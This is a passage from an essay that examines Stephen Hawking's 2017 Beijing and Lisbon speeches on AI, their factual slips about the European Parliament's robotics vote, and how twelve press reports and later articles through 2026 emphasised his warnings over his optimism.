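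The comparison with viruses is harder to reconcile with Lisbon. Hawking told Wired that someone *will* design a self-replicating AI, and one person would be enough. The Lisbon conditions are for people who want AI to go well, and someone who releases a virus has no interest in best practice. The danger would remain even if everybody in the Altice Arena had followed Hawking's advice. One answer would be to build defences in advance, as companies do against ordinary viruses. Another would be law, which can bind people who would never follow best practice voluntarily. Hawking did not connect either answer with the interview, but the most concrete example of preparation in the reports of the Lisbon speech was a proposal for new laws.

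### The European Parliament's report on robotics

In both speeches Hawking described a report on robots and AI that was before the European Parliament. In Beijing he dwelt on its more colourful ideas, such as an "electronic personhood" for the most advanced AI and a kill switch in every robot. He joked that a kill switch had not helped the crew stuck with the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Accounts of the Lisbon speech include no such jokes and mainly cover the call for basic values, urgent regulation and a European agency to supply technical, ethical and regulatory expertise. Both times he finished by explaining what would happen if members of the Parliament voted in favour.

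The European Parliament had already voted on civil law rules for robotics on 16 February 2017, ten weeks before the Beijing speech and almost nine months before the Lisbon one, according to its plenary record, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The published totals differ, but both show a majority of more than three to one. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017) gives the result as 396 votes to 123, while the Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives it as 451 to 138.

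The mistake probably came from an old news story. *MEPs vote on robots' legal status* (Kirkpatrick, 2017) summarised a BBC article of January 2017 about the report, including its claim that the world is on the cusp of a "new industrial" robot revolution. Hawking used nearly the same words in Beijing. The vote was still ahead in January, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that it was due in February. Whoever prepared the Beijing text seems to have kept the story's timing, and nobody corrected it when the passage was shortened for Lisbon.

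The Lisbon speech repeated another slip from the Beijing speech. According to the 2015 open letter, the field of AI focused largely on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose, meaning that they serve good and bad ends equally well. In both speeches, Hawking said this about a panel on AI's long-term future, which makes little sense because such a panel exists to think about purposes.

Hawking also made the vote sound more powerful than it was. The MEPs were asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose new rules. As EU Reporter noted, the Commission could refuse if it gave its reasons. In the debate before the vote, the Commission replied that EU laws on machinery and product safety already applied to robots, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

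The resolution is a good example of preparing well in advance for ordinary accidents, but it offers little on superintelligence. MEPs asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for some robots, a compensation fund, and in the long run a legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots responsible for the damage they cause. They also wanted it to watch for job losses and to guarantee that humans would control intelligent machines "at all times", but the European Parliament's summary of the resolution gives no method for keeping control of a machine cleverer than its owners.

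In December 2017 the Belgian liberal MEP Guy Verhofstadt responded to the Lisbon speech in an article for Project Syndicate. Verhofstadt (2017) credited Hawking with pointing out that European politicians had begun work on AI. He mentioned that Parliament had adopted its resolution in February, but did not correct Hawking. He disagreed with some of the proposals but thought the proposed agency was a sensible step, and he expected the world to need global rules eventually.

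The Commission proposed a general law on AI in 2021, and the EU published the final version, the AI Act, in July 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It doesn't make robots legal persons. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, among them social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

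The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will start in December 2027 for some systems and in August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to comply. The last of the rules will apply eleven and a half years after the vote that Hawking thought was still ahead. Raposo, who believes that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels only bought itself more time.

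## How the press reported the two speeches

The complaint that the press reported Hawking's warnings but not his hope could refer to the benefits he expected from AI, his statement that he was an optimist, or the headlines. Of twelve reports, ten on the Lisbon speech and two on the Beijing speech, all mention that AI might do good. Six quote or paraphrase his optimism, and a seventh quotes the conditions he attached to it. Nine have headlines that mention only the danger.

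### Twelve reports compared

Several other outlets drew on CNBC's *Stephen Hawking says A.I. could be 'worst event'* (2017), which appeared on the day of the Lisbon speech. CNBC put Hawking's warning in the headline, and none of the article's three key points mentioned his optimism. In the tenth paragraph, CNBC quoted his optimistic statement that he believed we can create AI for the good of the world.

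Four outlets credited CNBC, so all four could have used that sentence. London quoted it in full in *Stephen Hawking warns AI could ‘conceivably destroy’ civilization*, for the technology site TechRadar, as did Ibarrola (2017) in *Physicist Stephen Hawking*, for the Philippine news site Inquirer. UPI and The Week left it out, though UPI included an unrelated letter from Australian researchers about autonomous weapons.

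Among the other reports on the Lisbon speech, The Irish Times put Hawking's "I am an optimist" sentence in the fourth paragraph, while IBTimes UK, which printed long extracts, put it in the twelfth. Detrick paraphrased it for Fortune. VOA's *Stephen Hawking Says Technology Could End Poverty But Urges Caution* (2017) quoted his conditions but not the words "I am an optimist", and Inverse's *Stephen Hawking Warns of A.I. Danger* left out both. In their reports on the Beijing speech, neither CGTN nor the state-run China Daily (Ma, 2017, *Hawking highlights huge risks from AI*) mentioned that Hawking had called himself an optimist.

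The table shortens some headlines and summarises those of UPI and IBTimes UK.

| Report | Speech | Headline | Headline gives | His optimism in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC | Lisbon | AI could be "worst event" in our civilisation's history | Danger | Quoted |
| UPI | Lisbon | A warning about AI | Danger | Absent |
| London (TechRadar) | Lisbon | AI could "conceivably destroy" civilisation | Danger | Quoted |
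| Ibarrola (Inquirer) | Lisbon | AI "could be worst event" | Danger | Quoted |
| The Week | Lisbon | Humanity could be destroyed by AI | Danger | Absent |
| IBTimes UK | Lisbon | A warning about AI | Danger | Quoted |
| Inverse | Lisbon | AI could "destroy" humanity | Danger | Absent |
| The Irish Times | Lisbon | AI might be best and worst thing | Both | Quoted |
| Detrick (Fortune) | Lisbon | Will AI end poverty or kill us all? | Both | Paraphrased |
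| VOA | Lisbon | Technology could end poverty, but caution | Both | Conditions only |
| Ma (China Daily) | Beijing | Huge risks from AI | Danger | Absent |
| CGTN | Beijing | Will AI really lead to human extinction? | Danger | Absent |

The sample is small, not random, and entirely in English. The reports are also not independent of each other, because four of them borrowed from CNBC. But this copying does not explain the pattern, because five of the other eight reports also have headlines that cover only the danger.

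The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, also used "worst event" in its Lisbon headline, although its article opened with Hawking heralding a new dawn for humanity. ZDNet's headline for the Beijing speech, *Stephen Hawking issues familiar warning to China against AI* (2017), gave only the danger. The South China Morning Post asked whether AI would help or destroy the human race, and Computerworld put "infinitely helped" before destruction. In total, eleven of the sixteen headlines stressed the danger, and none gave only the hope. *Day one of GMIC* (Shao, 2017), CGTN's general report on the conference's first day, had a neutral headline.

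### What readers would have learned

All ten Lisbon reports said that people could do something about the danger, such as regulating AI or preparing for it. CNBC's first sentence describes AI as a possible disaster "unless society finds a way to control its development". Anyone who read past the headline therefore learned that the outcome depends on what people do, which is a large part of conditional optimism. That includes readers of UPI, The Week and Inverse, which never mentioned that Hawking was an optimist.

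CNBC, the Inquirer and The National all took their headlines from the "worst event" part of Hawking's Lisbon warning and left out the "unless" clause that opened it.

In Beijing, Hawking gave a warning qualified by "unless" before recalling his 2014 sentence about the end of the human race. Ma's article quoted the 2014 sentence first and the warning last, so a reader who stopped halfway would have read about extinction without the condition.

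Some reporters changed what Hawking meant. According to Inverse, he told the crowd that what AI can learn is infinite, but he had spoken of unlimited potential in what the *human* mind can learn. Inverse also opened by quoting him on "the worst thing ever to happen to humanity", leaving out the half of the sentence that gave the best thing as the alternative. Ibarrola made the opposite mistake and credited Hawking with a guarantee he did not give, by writing that he had emphasised that, with hard work and proper handling, a *Terminator*-like future "would never materialize".

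Several outlets also took the hopeful view from someone other than Hawking. CGTN followed his warnings with Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor, who told the conference that AI would generate tremendous wealth and that, although it might one day destroy humans, this was still far away. CNBC ended its report by saying that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was "really optimistic" about AI. The BBC had used Rollo Carpenter in the same way in 2014. This gives a reporter two sides to a story, but it makes Hawking the pessimist, even in an article that quotes him calling himself an optimist. It is better evidence for the complaint than a missing quotation, which may only reflect a lack of space.

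### Hawking's own complaint

Hawking had criticised the press before either speech. In October 2015, someone who taught AI told him on Reddit that the media often presented his view as a belief in "evil AI". He agreed that "media often misrepresent what is actually said", and used his comparison of the flooded anthill to explain that the risk came from competence rather than malice. The Independent's report on these answers had a headline about AI wiping out humanity.

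In context, Hawking's complaint about the press doesn't support the claim that reporters dropped his hope. He and the teacher were discussing what kind of danger AI posed, and he did not say that the press had exaggerated how serious it was. The ants in his example drown, so a headline about humanity being wiped out did not wildly distort it. But the headline left out his request that the teacher encourage students to think about how to make sure AI is used well.

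### Why headlines favour danger

One explanation is that bad news attracts readers. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, using data from Upworthy, a US website known for clickbait. Upworthy had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. The data covered 22,743 of these trials, with about 105,000 variants, and the researchers analysed the 12,448 trials that passed their filters. In an average headline of about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by about 1 per cent.

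The effect is small. The average click rate was 1.39 per cent, so one more negative word would bring roughly 32 extra clicks for every 100,000 times the site showed a headline, though that might still matter to a site that depends on traffic. Because every headline in a trial belonged to the same story, the difference cannot come from some stories being grimmer than others. Editors covering the Lisbon speech had a similar choice, since it could have supported a more or less negative headline.

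In the Hawking case, however, the results don't clearly predict that a headline about AI destroying humanity would attract more clicks than a hopeful one, because such a headline is frightening as well as negative. The researchers expected words associated with fear to attract clicks, but found that they slightly reduced them. They suggest that fear may matter more when people decide what to share, which they do in public, than when they decide what to read.

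Upworthy was also only one site, and an unusual one that branded itself as a source of positive news. Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, reported that 22 per cent of its tests might not have properly randomised which headlines visitors saw, probably because of a caching fault between June 2013 and January 2014. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

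The effect on sharing is larger for ordinary news sites. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, studied 95,282 articles from the Daily Mail, the Guardian, The New York Times and the New York Post. They estimated that users were 1.91 times as likely to share links to negative articles, with a much stronger effect on Facebook than on Twitter. They allowed for other differences between articles, but they could not assign negativity at random, so unmeasured factors may explain part of the gap. Earlier research was mixed, and they cite a study of Dutch news in which positive articles did better.

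Neither study was about AI, and neither shows what editors covering Hawking's speeches were thinking. But they suggest that an editor who wanted to attract readers had some reason to emphasize his warnings over his optimism.

Only a comparison between what Hawking said and what reporters printed can show how fairly they treated him. The overall tone of AI coverage is not enough to judge this. If a newspaper ran ten cheerful stories about new gadgets and one about Hawking's fears, its AI coverage would be positive on average, but it could still have quoted him selectively. A newspaper that was gloomy about AI could also have reported one of the speeches fairly.

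### The case for the reporters

When Hawking died in March 2018, Fortune (2018) described him, along with Elon Musk, as one of the most prominent voices warning about AI. That same month, Ingham, who had heard the Lisbon speech, wrote that headlines had been full of Hawking's predictions of doom, "but the reality was more complex".

A different criticism came in December, in Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018), which asked whether doomsday headlines could substitute for deep knowledge. It quoted the science writer Michael Brooks, who had reviewed Hawking's last book and found its observations about AI "curiously prosaic". His example was a passage in which AI opens up advances in every area of science and society but also brings dangers. Such balanced statements are hard to disagree with or turn into headlines. If Brooks was right, the press made Hawking sound more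 alarming partly because his full view was rather bland.

In the reporters' defence, a warning from a famous scientist is news, and both speeches were full of warnings. A report that presented either speech as cheerful would have misled readers more than CNBC's did. London wrote that Hawking had spoken with as much optimism as caution, but that it was easy to be drawn to the negatives "especially as there are more of them". The longest published extracts from Lisbon contain more about dangers than about benefits, and in Beijing Hawking himself apologised for his "talk of doom".

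The defence is weaker if news has to be new. Hawking had been giving these warnings for years, and ZDNet called the one in Beijing "familiar" in its headline. He had seldom expressed optimism about AI before 2017, so an editor could reasonably have led with that. VOA came closest, with a headline that began with ending poverty and finished with a call for caution. It summarised the speech fairly and was no longer than the other headlines.

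### Old warnings in new articles

After Hawking's death, journalists quoted him whenever fears about AI returned, often choosing the 2014 sentence. The New York Post repeated it in May 2023. Snopes, a fact-checking site, confirmed that he had said it and added the Lisbon warning as CNBC had reported it, including the condition that began with "unless". In March 2024 the British entertainment site LADbible used the 2014 sentence again but dated the interview to 2012 (LADbible, 2024).

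Disturbing videos of Hawking spread online in October 2025, and LADbible's *Stephen Hawking's warning about AI before he died* paired the 2014 sentence with his fear in the Wired interview that AI might "replace humans altogether". LADbible called this his final warning for humanity, but the Lisbon speech came after the Wired interview.

The largest revival came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he was concerned that Anthropic and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that his post drew more than 110 million views and that millions of people discovered that AI researchers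 routinely calculate the risk of human extinction. Because people had given similar warnings before, Lichtenberg (2026) asked in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* why this one had spread so much further.

Hawking gave one of those earlier warnings. Bored Panda's *Stephen Hawking’s 2014 Warning About AI Resurfaces* linked him to Coxon. The site also ran the article under the headlines *Stephen Hawking Had Issued A Terrifying Warning About Unchecked AI* and *Anthropic Researcher Quits With Disturbing AI Warnings*. It begins with the BBC interview, then covers a 2015 open letter and his last book, which, according to the article, urges scientists and governments to control AI strictly.

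Bored Panda also wrote that Hawking appreciated the technology that let him communicate but "wasn't as appreciative" of AI. But that technology used a simple form of AI, which he had praised in the same BBC interview. Accounts of the open letter also differ. Bored Panda describes it as a warning to the United Nations that Hawking signed with around a thousand other researchers, whereas in 2024 LADbible had said there were 100 experts. They may have meant the letter of January 2015, which was a call for research.

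The 2014 sentence suits articles like these better than most of what Hawking said in 2017. It is short, makes sense on its own, and concerns extinction, which people were arguing about after Coxon's post. The optimist sentence is harder to use because it depends on the list of precautions that follows it, and a writer who quoted both would have to explain how they fit together.

On 26 September, the Russian site InoSMI, which translates foreign articles, published its version of a LADbible piece under a headline saying that Hawking's eerie prophecy was starting to come true. The article itself is much calmer. It softens his Wired remark to say that AI might replace people only in a number of fields, and it says there is no evidence that existing systems can redesign themselves without control or destroy civilisation.
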